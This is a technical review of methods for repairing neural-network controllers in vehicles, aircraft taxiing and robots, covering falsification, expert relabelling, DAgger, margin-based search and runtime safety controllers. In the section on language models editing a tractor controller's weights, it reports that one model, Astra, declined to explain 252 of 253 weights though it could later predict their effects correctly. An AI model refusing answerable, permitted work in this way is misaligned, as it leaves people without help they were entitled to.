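KataGo can learn from a bad position by playing on until one side wins. Repairing a vehicle's controller takes an extra step, because a falsifier returns a starting state from which the run goes wrong, while the training program needs network inputs paired with right outputs. The usual way to get from one to the other is this:

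1. Search for starting states from which the whole system violates its requirement.
2. Replay the failing runs and record the inputs that the network received.
3. Attach a corrected label to each input, add the pairs to the training data and retrain.

The search judges the whole run, but retraining treats every input separately, as if it were an image to classify.

Searching the whole system can expose errors that nobody would have thought to write a requirement for. In a test of VERIFAI, Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car that had to change lanes to avoid a broken-down car and some traffic cones. The moving car started to change lanes when a network estimated that the cones were less than 15 m away. The falsifier varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the moving car. It found that the network missed the cones when the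 car behind them was orange, so the lane change started too late and the cars crashed.

### Exact labels for TaxiNet

TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The flight simulator that renders the network's pictures stores the true values of both, so every picture comes with an exact label. Choosing which pictures to add is harder than labelling them.

Fremont and colleagues looked for the causes of TaxiNet's failures by plotting the margin of every simulated run against each starting condition, such as the time of day. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim, but nearly always succeeded in the late morning. Its performance varied little along the runway except near the crossing with the second runway, which hides the markings.

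The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Fremont and colleagues compared pictures from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They then simulated cloudless days with and without shadows. Afternoon performance fluctuated strongly with shadows but held steady without them, which confirmed that the shadow was the cause.

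To check whether the network or the hand-written steering rule was at fault, they also repeated the failing runs, giving the steering rule the true distance and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's errors were responsible for all the failures. This test works because TaxiNet has a separate steering rule whose inputs have known true values. A network that turns pictures directly into steering commands has no such intermediate estimates to replace.

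For retraining, Fremont and colleagues generated new scenes and took one picture from each, rather than using pictures from the failing runs. They made three training sets this way, all the same size as the original.

| Training scenes | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Spread evenly over the possible conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
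| Concentrated on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on selecting failures. Retraining on the random or evenly spread set produced 27 or 28 of the 31 points gained, presumably because these sets included times of day and weather that the original set had covered poorly. It removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but not the failures at the crossing.

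Half of the scenes in the last set came from between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway, compared with a fifth in the random set. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Over the rest of the runway, it did worse than with either of the other two new sets. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is only a prototype.

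### Why extra pictures of the failures did worse

In a more typical repair, described in an appendix, Fremont and colleagues took the network already trained on random scenes, added 20% more pictures and continued training. The share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85% when the added pictures showed more random scenes, but fell to 73% when they all came from the 200 m around the crossing.

They also used a search to choose the scenes. It repeatedly shifted probability towards conditions in which runs had failed, and after about 1,200 runs it placed 79% of the scenes between 1,400 and 1,600 m and most of the rest just before 1,400 m. Adding pictures from this distribution left the success rate at 82%.

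The network had already done worst at the crossing, and only a tenth of the starting positions lie in those 200 m. Most of the fall to 73% must therefore come from the network doing worse than before on other parts of the runway.

An excess of pictures from the crossing doesn't seem to explain the 73% result. Pictures from the 200 m around the crossing make up a tenth of a random set, and adding 20% more pictures, all from there, raises their share to a quarter. The training set that gave 86% also took a quarter of its pictures from that area. The training differed, however. In the 86% case, Fremont and colleagues used a completely new training set, and their validation set (pictures held back to monitor training) consisted of random scenes. In the 73% case, they continued training an existing network and added crossing pictures to the validation set too, which would make regressions elsewhere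 harder to notice.

The pictures may also be part of the problem. If the crossing hides the markings, a picture may not contain enough information to locate the aircraft. The label is still exact, but the network can match it only by memorising incidental details, much as small classifiers memorise images that are too hard for them. Further training on such pictures could damage what the network has learned about ordinary ones. This would explain why the aircraft kept straying at the crossing, but not why training on pictures chosen by the search, mostly from the same place, did no harm overall.

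Only one network was trained on each set, so some of the difference between 73% and 82% may be due to chance. Still, neither of the targeted additions did as well as adding more random scenes. Qi and Wang similarly found little benefit from selecting failures when they tested on unselected questions.

A failure labelled exactly in a simulator may never happen outside it. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a track, where a real self-driving car turned right as a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. More than a third of the simulated failures would therefore have been poor guides to what needed repair. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the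 track.

Some real failures also do not occur in simulation. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) describes a network that flew a real quadrotor into an obstacle. When the researchers restarted the run in simulation from just before the collision, the same network avoided the obstacle, so searching that simulator from the same state would have found no failure to relabel.

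### Asking an expert controller

If a network outputs the steering command itself, a simulator can't provide a true value as the label, and there may be no single right command, but an expert controller can supply a good one. The simplest approach is to record the expert steering and train the network to imitate it, but the recordings contain only states that the expert reaches. A small error can put the network in a state that the expert never had to recover from, where the network is likely to make another error.

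*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage when one mistake leads to others. Suppose a run has $T$ decisions and the network disagrees with the expert on a share $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Each decision has at most about an $\epsilon$ chance of being the first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ decisions, so the expected number of spoiled decisions is at most $T^2\epsilon$. A controller that steers five times a second makes 300 decisions in a minute. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, it would average 0.3 mistakes if mistakes didn't lead to others, but the bound allows up to 90.

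Their remedy, dataset aggregation or DAgger, asks the expert about the states that the network reaches:

1. Record the expert controlling the system, and train a network to imitate it.
2. Let the network control the system, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new network on everything, and return to step 2.

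The expert may also make some of the decisions in the first few rounds, so that a poor early network doesn't fill the data with states that later networks will never reach. DAgger uses neither a falsifier nor a requirement, and it labels every visited state, including those from successful runs.

Let $J$ be the expected cost of a run, with each step costing at most 1. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one network $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

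$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}.$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the smallest average error that any single network could achieve over the states from all $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one departure from the expert's action can add to the cost if the expert controls the rest of the run. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. But if one wrong command can crash the aircraft, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation.

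The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Linear controllers can meet this assumption, but networks with several layers generally don't, so the evidence for DAgger on those networks comes mainly from experiments.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with linear controllers on two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person supplied the right steering for each picture. Training on more of the person's own laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were so similar that they contained no examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off.

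In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a controller trained only on its play had no examples of what to do right beside an obstacle and often got stuck there. DAgger added those positions to the training data, labelled with the expert's actions. Its best controller covered an average distance of 3,030 on levels about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

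### Model-predictive control as the expert

DAgger finds failures only if they occur in ordinary runs. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, added a falsifier that searches for failures. Their networks steer a simulated car or quadrotor along a fixed path. From any starting point in a given region, the vehicle must stay within a set distance of the path until it reaches the target region. It must also keep making progress, which the falsifier checks using the direction of the vehicle's velocity.

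The falsifier extends the gradient attack on images to a whole run. Let $x_j$ be the vehicle's state after $j$ steps, $u_j$ the network's command in that state, $\tau$ the time between commands, and $f(x,u)$ the rate at which the state changes. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting state $x_0$ and simulate the run.
2. If the run meets the requirement, find the state $x_j$ that comes closest to breaking it, and the direction $\Delta x_j$ that would take it over the limit.
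3. Calculate how the starting state should change to push $x_j$ in that direction, which is $\Delta x_0 = K_j^{\top}\Delta x_j$.
4. Move the starting state a small step along $\Delta x_0$, keeping it inside the permitted region, and simulate again.
5. After a violation or a fixed number of steps, begin again from a new random state.

The matrix $K_j$ describes how sensitive the state at step $j$ is to the starting state. It begins as the identity matrix, and each step of the run multiplies it by one more factor:

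$$K_{j+1} = \Bigl(I + \tau\Bigl(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial x_j}\Bigr)\Bigr)K_j .$$

The term $\partial u_j/\partial x_j$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, and the other derivatives come from the vehicle model.

For example, suppose the state is the distance from the path, the command is the rate at which it changes, and $\tau = 0.2$. If the network reduces its command by 0.5 for each extra metre, the factor is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, and two runs that start 1 m apart are 0.35 m apart after ten steps. If the network wrongly increases its command by 0.5 for each extra metre, the factor is 1.1 and the runs are 2.6 m apart after ten steps.

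Clavière and colleagues compared this gradient search with random sampling, giving each 250 simulations. The gradient search found failures in all ten quadrotor networks and 12 of the 13 car networks. Random sampling found failures in none of the quadrotor networks and five of the car networks.

Corrected labels come from model-predictive control (MPC), a method that uses a model of the vehicle to plan its next $k$ commands. It carries out only the first one, then observes the new state and plans again. From the current state $x_0$, the expert solves

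$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{k-1}} \; \|\mathrm{pos}(x_k) - g\| + R(u_0,\dots,u_{k-1}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = x_i + \tau f(x_i,u_i).$$

The goal $g$ is a point on the path some way ahead of the vehicle, $\mathrm{pos}(x_k)$ is the planned position after $k$ steps, and $R$ penalises large commands. The first command of the solution, $u_0$, becomes the label for $x_0$. The reason to replace this procedure with a small network is that solving the problem at every step is slow.

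After each search, the program gets the expert's command for the states along the failing runs. It keeps a state only if that command differs enough from the network's, which avoids retraining the network on what it already does well. However, the state with the largest disagreement may not be where the failure began. A slight steering error early on might fall below the threshold, while a state two seconds later, when the vehicle can no longer recover, is labelled because the disagreement is large. The program can also sample states near the failing runs, since runs that pass close to a failing one are likely to fail too.

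The new examples join all the earlier ones, because a network trained only on the latest failures would probably lose its correct behaviour. Training started with 200 examples for the car and 100 for the quadrotor, and each round added 100 for the car and 50 for the quadrotor. The networks were tiny, with one to four layers of 3 to 20 neurons. A repair counted as successful if, within 25 rounds, the falsifier reached its limit without finding a failure.

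By that standard, it succeeded in 20 of 25 cases for the car and 24 of 25 for the quadrotor, usually within five rounds. All five car networks that failed had only three or four neurons in their first layer, and all 16 with at least five succeeded. The one quadrotor failure was on by far the most sharply curved path. These cases suggest that the remaining failures were partly due to the difficulty of copying the expert with such a small network, or of following such a tight path, but Clavière and colleagues did not test either explanation.

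### What the success rates leave open

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a network is correct. The gradient search found no failures in one of the 13 car networks, but random sampling found two and a search over an evenly spaced grid found another. A loop that stopped when the gradient search found nothing would have accepted that network. Fine-tuning also does not guarantee progress from round to round, as *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out.

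The expert isn't necessarily safe either. Its optimisation problem includes neither the permitted distance from the path nor the target region. A plan that cuts across a bend and leaves the permitted strip therefore receives no higher penalty than one that stays inside, if both end at the same point with the same effort. Clavière and colleagues acknowledge that such an expert is not guaranteed to meet the requirement, and they adjusted its cost function by trial and error until it did in practice. For a harder task, a developer would have to run falsification on the expert before trusting its labels.

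Their experiments also don't compare the procedure with training on the same number of expert labels from ordinary runs, so they show that the whole procedure works on these paths but not how much of the success comes from looking for failures. The TaxiNet case is a reason not to assume that the search helped.

### Two good actions and a bad average

Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a tree. The expert sometimes steers left, with command $-1$, and sometimes right, with command $+1$. Training usually minimises the squared error, and for these two labels

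$$(u+1)^2 + (u-1)^2$$

is smallest at $u = 0$, which takes the vehicle into the tree. Both labels were good, and the network has learned their average correctly.

Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, explain why MPC often produces such labels. Obstacles can leave several separate routes to the goal, and a robot arm with spare joints can reach the same position in many ways. The numerical solver tends to stop at the solution nearest its initial guess, so two almost identical states can receive very different commands.

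Marquez Julbe and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random numbers into a command like those in its training data. It can generate left turns and right turns without averaging them. But it may alternate between the two if it chooses independently at every step, so they steer each new sample towards the previous command. They ran the model on a real arm with seven joints, sending 250 commands a second. It was more than 70 times as fast as solving the MPC problem and reached the goal more often than the solver that had supplied its training data.

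De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, keep the squared error but give better solutions more weight. Their expert swings up a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm in as little time as possible. If it needs time $t$ from a given state and $\bar t$ is the average for similar states on other runs, the example's weight is

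$$w = \frac{q}{1 + e^{\,p(t - \bar t)}} + (1 - q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ control how strongly the weights depend on the time. Take $p = 5$ and $q = 0.8$, and suppose that steering right is 0.4 seconds faster than the average and steering left 0.4 seconds slower. The weights are 0.90 and 0.30, and the best compromise moves from 0 to 0.51. That is closer to the better solution but may still hit the tree. Two equally fast solutions get equal weights, so the method does nothing for them, as De Baecke and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, removing the weights noticeably increased the number of failed runs.

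### Choosing which decisions to label

Expert labels take a lot of computation when each one requires solving a hard optimisation problem. De Baecke and colleagues' expert took 114 milliseconds per command on average and up to 733, and training used about 1.2 million labelled states. To reduce the number of queries, they train the network to predict the time left until the pendulum reaches its target. On a good run, this prediction should fall by one time step at each step. Where it stalls or jumps, the network has probably made a mistake, and the program queries the expert about the states around that point.

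This matched DAgger's performance with less than half the data and about a third of the training time. The network and the expert each succeeded in about 96% of 1,000 simulated starts, and the network also worked on a real pendulum. Unlike the rule based on disagreement, the prediction is unaffected by an unusual command that does no harm later in the run. However, it depends on the network's own estimate and requires a task with a clear finishing time.

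*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) gets more training data from each correction. An expert takes over when a robot goes wrong, and the program then generates extra states around the recorded correction, each with a path back to it. The program matches how far these states deviate from the correction to the size of the errors that the trained robot is likely to make.

In driving, the important decisions often come before the visible failure. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car from camera images. An expert program with full access to the simulator took over when, for instance, the car was about to collide. The researchers trained the model on the expert's driving for the next 2.5 seconds. They had no expert actions for the second before the takeover, so they labelled it with a written warning, such as an instruction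 to slow down, which the model learned to produce and then act on. They mixed in the original training data to prevent forgetting. The average time to collision rose by 11.76% and the driving score rose by 4.93 points to 89.72, but the method also includes a stage of reinforcement learning, so these gains can't be attributed to relabelling alone.

### When a better driver is a worse teacher

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, checked the expert's labels. They queried the same expert program, PDM-Lite, in states shortly before SimLingo's collisions and simulated the plans it produced. In about 30% of these states, the expert's plan also led to a collision. PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and reacts to danger mainly by braking, so it is no help when the car can no longer stop in time but could still swerve.

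The modified expert also considers several speeds at junctions and paths shifted sideways, away from the other road user's direction of travel. It keeps only plans that avoid a collision in simulation, and takes over close to the last moment at which such a plan exists. It also ignores vehicles outside SimLingo's field of view. If an expert brakes for a car outside the student's view, the student receives different labels for pictures that look the same, and squared or absolute errors will again push it towards a compromise.

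These are the shares of successful runs on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes. Before retraining, SimLingo succeeded on 67.3%.

| Expert | Expert driving alone | SimLingo after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| Modified expert | 81.8% | 73.5% |

Retraining with the stronger driver raised the driving score by almost 3 points but did not improve the success rate. Retraining with the weaker driver worked better, but the two repairs also differ in when the expert takes over, so the choice of expert doesn't explain the whole gap. Removing any one of the three changes to the expert lowered the success rate by 3.7 to 4.6 points, and leaving out the labels from before the takeover lowered it by 5.5. The benchmark has only 220 routes, so each of these differences is about 8 to 12 routes, and the ranking of the changes could easily be chance.

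The gains extended to much longer routes, where the driving score doubled from 22 to 44, and to unfamiliar situations, where the success rate rose from 55% to 66%. In the familiar versions of the same scenarios, the success rate barely changed and the driving score fell by 2.4 points. All these results come from a simulator that assumes other drivers won't react while the expert carries out its plan.

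A drone experiment shows how relabelling can stall. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network to fly through simulated forests by imitating a planner that had extra information about its surroundings. On recorded flights the network's commands were typically within 0.04 m/s of the planner's, yet it failed all 60 test missions. To find out why, Lee swapped parts of the input. Replacing the record of the network's previous command changed its output by 0.85 m/s, but replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01 m/s. The network had learned to repeat its previous command, which works well on an expert's smooth flight because each command is almost the same as the last.

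One round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1%. A second round reduced it to 12.8%, and four versions of a third gave 11.1% to 15.6%. Hiding the previous command from the network didn't help, because it started copying its measured speed instead. The new labels were meant to correct the network's behaviour in the states it reached, but its error there stayed near 0.5 m/s from round to round. Lee then left the first-round network unchanged and added a run-time filter that remembered obstacles from the last 15 seconds and overrode dangerous commands. This raised the success rate to 52.2%, a larger gain than any round of relabelling produced.

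## Correcting a controller by optimising the whole system

Relabelling assumes that each of a controller's decisions has a right answer and that an expert can supply it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reject that assumption. Their argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can tell whether a single control decision is right by looking at it alone, so there is no corrected label to attach to it.
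2. Engineers can judge the behaviour of the whole system, because they can state what the vehicle or engine must do and compute a margin for every run.
3. A repair should therefore look for changes that raise the margin or turn failing runs into passing ones.

A program can correct the controller by searching for better commands and retraining the network on them, or by changing the weights directly without labels.

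### A braking car

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Braking steadily at rate $a$ from speed $v$ takes $v^2/2a$ metres, so this car needs at least $400/10 = 40$ m to stop.

Suppose the network does not brake until the obstacle is 30 m away. A program that labels this moment cannot provide a good command, because even with full braking the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The correction must apply to a moment at least half a second earlier, when the car was at least 40 m away and the command to keep going looked harmless.

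At 50 m, any constant braking from 4 to 5 m/s² stops the car in time, so a label of 4.5 would treat 4.2 as an error although both are safe. Whether doing nothing is right at 50 m depends on what the network does next. It could wait another half-second if it then braked fully, but the car would crash if it then braked at only 4 m/s².

The margin avoids both difficulties. Let it be the distance left when the car stops, counted as negative if the simulated car stops beyond the obstacle. For constant braking from 50 m,

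$$\text{margin} = 50 - \frac{200}{a}.$$

This gives −16.7 m for braking at 3 m/s², 0 m for 4 m/s² and 10 m for 5 m/s². Full braking from 30 m gives −10 m, and starting earlier adds 2 m for every tenth of a second. A search that varies the strength and timing of the braking can use these numbers to find a safe run without knowing the right command at each moment.

### Scoring a run with temporal logic

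Most requirements have several parts, so engineers need a rule for combining their margins. Signal temporal logic provides one:

- A comparison such as $d > 5$ has margin $d - 5$.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins.
- "Always", over a stated period, takes the smallest margin in that period.
- "Eventually" takes the largest.

Lyu and colleagues' main example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a safe distance. They require

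$$\Box_{[0,50]}\bigl(d \ge d_{\text{safe}} + 1.4\,v \;\wedge\; v \le 30\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the gap between the cars, $v$ is the speed of the following car, $\Box_{[0,50]}$ means "always from 0 to 50 seconds" and $\wedge$ means "and". Take $d_{\text{safe}} = 10$ m. At a moment when the gap is 45 m and the speed 20 m/s, the first condition has margin $45 - 10 - 28 = 7$ and the second has margin 10, so the margin at that moment is 7. The margin of the run is the lowest such value in the 50 seconds.

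The calculation compares 7 metres with 10 metres per second as if they had the same unit. Changing the unit of speed never changes whether a run passes, but it can change which condition sets the margin, and so which condition a search optimises.

### Searching for better commands

AutoRepair, from Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, uses the margin to produce corrected labels. They describe it as a form of adversarial training that gets its labels in a new way. It works as follows:

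1. Simulate 10,000 runs with random inputs, such as the acceleration of the car in front, and compute the margin of each.
2. In each failing run, find the time $\tau_S$ at which the violation starts and the time $\tau_E$ at which it ends.
3. Search for a patch, a sequence of commands that replaces the network's own commands from time $t_L$ to time $t_U$.
4. Simulate the run again, with the network in control before and after the patch. If the run still fails somewhere, repeat from step 2.
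5. Add the states and commands of the repaired run to the training data and retrain the network.

If $c$ is the network's original command sequence and $c'$ is the patch, the search in step 3 has two aims:

$$\max_{c'}\; \text{margin of the run up to } \tau_E, \qquad \min_{c'}\; \mathrm{dist}(c', c), \qquad\text{with } t_L \le \tau_S,\;\; t_L < t_U \le \tau_E.$$

The patch has to start no later than the violation, because later commands can't undo a violation that has already happened. The program defines each patch by its start and end times and four command values, which it joins with straight lines. A genetic algorithm keeps 40 candidate patches and mutates and recombines the better ones over ten generations, using a simulation to score each candidate.

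The two aims conflict. Suppose the network brakes at 3 m/s² from 50 m. Braking at 4.1 m/s² leaves 1.2 m to spare and changes the command by 1.1 m/s², while braking at 5 m/s² leaves 10 m and changes it by 2 m/s². Neither is better on both counts, so the search returns a set of patches that balance the two aims differently. Lyu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among the safe patches: the one with the smallest margin, the one most similar to the original commands, and a random one.

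Two networks were repaired for each of three simulated systems: cruise control, an engine's fuel controller and a water tank. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new runs that met the requirement.

| Network | Original | Smallest margin | Most similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
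| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

The best of each network's three repairs improved it by 0.4 to 14.2 points. A developer could have picked that repair without seeing these results, because it also did best on the 10,000 runs used for retraining. But 6 of the 18 repairs made the system less safe, and no way of choosing patches was reliable. One repair of the first cruise-control network raised the number of failing runs from 26 to 240.

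The patched runs all met the requirement, so the damage must have happened in retraining, which Lyu and colleagues also name as a likely cause. AutoRepair optimises the whole run, but it then trains the network to match one command at a time. If the network copies a patch slightly wrongly, it can reach states that the patched run never visited, just as it can when it copies an expert's recordings. Because the search is partly random, similar failures may also receive quite different patches, and the network may learn a compromise between them that isn't necessarily safe, even if both patches are.

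The search is also slow. Patching one failing run took as long as 160 to 280 ordinary simulations. For the second cruise-control network, which had 1,800 failing runs, the search took nearly 12 days of computing in total.

### Searching for better weights

ContrRep, the method in Lyu and colleagues' 2024 paper, avoids this gap between good runs and a good network by changing the weights and then running the whole system to test the result. It starts with 100 tests and a list of suspect weights from a separate fault-finding method. An evolutionary search then tries new values for those weights, each between half and twice the current value, and selects for networks that pass the most tests.

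In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues damaged four small controllers that had passed all 100 tests by setting ten weights in each to random values. The list of suspect weights contained these ten, either alone or with two or four undamaged weights to simulate an imprecise method for locating faults. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed over ten repairs.

| Network | Before repair | Ten damaged weights listed | Two sound weights added | Four sound weights added |
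|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 20 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
| Cruise control 2 | 24 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| Fuel control 1 | 52 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 82.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 35 | 72.9 | 43.8 | 59.6 |

Adding sound weights to the list sometimes helped, probably because the search tries more candidates when the list is longer. The cruise-control repairs broke almost none of the tests that had passed, but the fuel-controller repairs did worse. With two sound weights on the list, the repair of the second fuel controller fixed 21 of 65 failing tests on average but broke 12 of the 35 that had passed. The search counts fixed and broken tests equally, so it accepts such a repair whenever the total number of passing tests rises.

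These faults differ from the ones developers usually face. A network that fails because its training data lacked dim mornings doesn't have ten bad weights to find. Repair was also easier in the experiments because the list of suspects always contained every damaged weight. However, the search could rarely restore the old values because it can't change a weight's sign or more than double it, so it often had to find another combination that worked.

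ContrRep needs 250,000 to 350,000 simulations per repair. A faster version uses the margin to skip some of them. It runs the failing tests in order, starting with the one closest to passing, and as soon as one still fails, it assumes that the rest would too. It treats the passing tests similarly, starting with the one closest to failing. This cut the number of simulations by 43% to 84% but usually gave a worse repair. The assumption also doesn't always hold. On the second cruise-control network, the full search found weights that fixed tests with very low margins while others that had only just failed kept failing.

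### A language model that edits weights

A program could work out which weights to change instead of trying thousands of candidates. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) gave this task to two language models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The network had 253 weights and steered a tractor along a path. It had been trained on a tractor with quick steering, but the new tractor's wheels took 0.45 seconds to start responding to a command and then turned slowly. In simulation, the network steered the new tractor more than 2 m off 352 of 512 test paths.

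The models received the weights as text, along with the tractor's equations, and wrote new weights without running any code. Oksanen first asked Fable for ten independent repairs with no simulation. All ten replies correctly said that the steering oscillated because the wheels lagged behind the commands, but only two of the repairs removed all the failures. Five others improved on the original and three made it worse.

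Each model could then submit up to 25 proposals in a session. After each proposal, it received the results of 64 simulated paths and a recording of one run. The score in the table is the average sideways error in centimetres plus 200 times the share of failed paths, so lower is better.

| Method | Simulated evaluations | Score | Failures on 512 new paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | none | 190.5 | 352 |
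| Fable, better of the two successful repairs | none | 12.7 | 0 |
| Fable | 25 | 9.4 | 1 |
| Astra | 25 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Random changes, median of five searches | 25 | 15.4 | 1 to 28 |
| Random changes, median of five searches | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 to 9 |
| Further reinforcement learning, best network | 20 million steps | 2.8 | 0 |

Both models beat the typical random search with the same number of evaluations. Reinforcement learning, which tries commands and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, was much more accurate but used about ten times as much simulated driving as a model's 25 evaluations. The evidence on the models is thin, because each had only one session and Oksanen was still developing the prompt during those sessions.

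Astra changed 144 weights and kept much of the old network's structure. Fable set 227 weights to zero and wrote its own controller into the rest, which is closer to replacing the network than repairing it. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it has no term like the performance cost $J$ to reward staying close to the original.

Oksanen asked Astra what each of the controller's 253 weights did. Astra declined to answer for 252 of them, saying that the effect of one weight on the closed loop can't be judged locally. In another test, Astra had to predict whether changing each weight would make the steering more or less stable, and it was right about all 248 weights that Oksanen scored. The effect of a single weight can be predicted, but doing so requires a model of the tractor as well as the network.

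### Using the margin as a reward

Reinforcement learning can also use the margin itself. *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) presents STLGym, a tool that replaces a simulator's usual reward with the margin. A developer can then continue training a faulty network from the starting states where it failed.

The difficulty is that the margin depends on the whole run. For instance, if TaxiNet's aircraft strays 2.1 m from the centreline early on, the margin can't rise above −0.6 however well the network steers, so its later commands earn no credit, even though the same commands from the same positions would on a run without the early mistake. STLGym therefore keeps a record of the run so far and computes the reward from it. *TGPO* (2025) compares its method with other ways of supplying this history, such as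 a network with memory or extra inputs that act as flags.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, tested STLGym on two simulated systems. They divided the starting states into small regions and used a verifier to find those from which the original network provably succeeded. In one system, an underwater vehicle had to keep a safe distance from a pipe for 30 seconds. STLGym changed almost nothing with one of the three reinforcement-learning algorithms. With the other two, it repaired 69.5% and 81.3% of the regions that contained failures, but the repaired networks no longer provably succeeded from some regions where the original had.

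The other system was the mountain car, a standard test in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. STLGym's best result repaired 23.9% of the failing regions, and 89.1% of the regions that had a proof lost it. The network may still behave correctly in a region that lost its proof, because the verifier can't prove every true statement, but the developer no longer knows whether it does.

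The mountain car also shows that a higher margin isn't always a step towards a working controller. The requirement is to reach the top eventually, so the margin is the car's furthest position to the right minus the position of the goal. Pushing harder to the right can raise the margin a little, but the car has to drive left to reach the top. When Lu and colleagues tried to improve the margin by following its gradient, the search got stuck at networks with low margins.

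The paper's own method, ISAR, makes random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a lower score to escape such dead ends. It rejects any change that causes a failure in a sample of starting states from the proven regions. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for the mountain car, and no region lost its proof. Without the rule that protects proven regions, 9 regions lost their proof for the underwater vehicle and 29 for the mountain car.

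### Judging a single decision after all

A single decision can be judged if a model of the system is available. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair a network with a safety controller that checks each command before the system carries it out. The safety controller looks for a sequence of later commands that would keep the system safe for a fixed number of steps. If it finds one, the network's command goes ahead. If not, the safety controller substitutes a command that has a safe continuation.

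By this test, the braking car may do nothing for half a second at 50 m, because full braking afterwards can still stop it in time, but it must not do so at 40 m. At 30 m no command passes, but a safety controller that predicts far enough ahead would have intervened before then. The test therefore places the correction at the right time and doesn't penalise a command for differing from a preferred value. However, it can't determine which of several safe commands is best.

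A simple repair trains the network on the commands of the combined system and repeats this until the safety controller stops intervening. But the network then learns to imitate the safety controller's substitute commands, which are chosen without regard to performance. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss of performance that can grow with the square of the number of steps, $H$. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. If each step has a cost of at most 1 and the safety controller intervenes in a share $\epsilon_1$ of runs, it can add at most $\epsilon_1 H$ to the average cost, because the other runs don't change.

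To reduce the loss, Zhou and colleagues compute new runs that are safe but stay as close as possible to what the original network $\pi_{\text{old}}$ would do:

$$\min \;\tfrac12\sum_t \bigl\|u_t - \pi_{\text{old}}(x_t)\bigr\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t),\;\; x_t \text{ safe for every } t.$$

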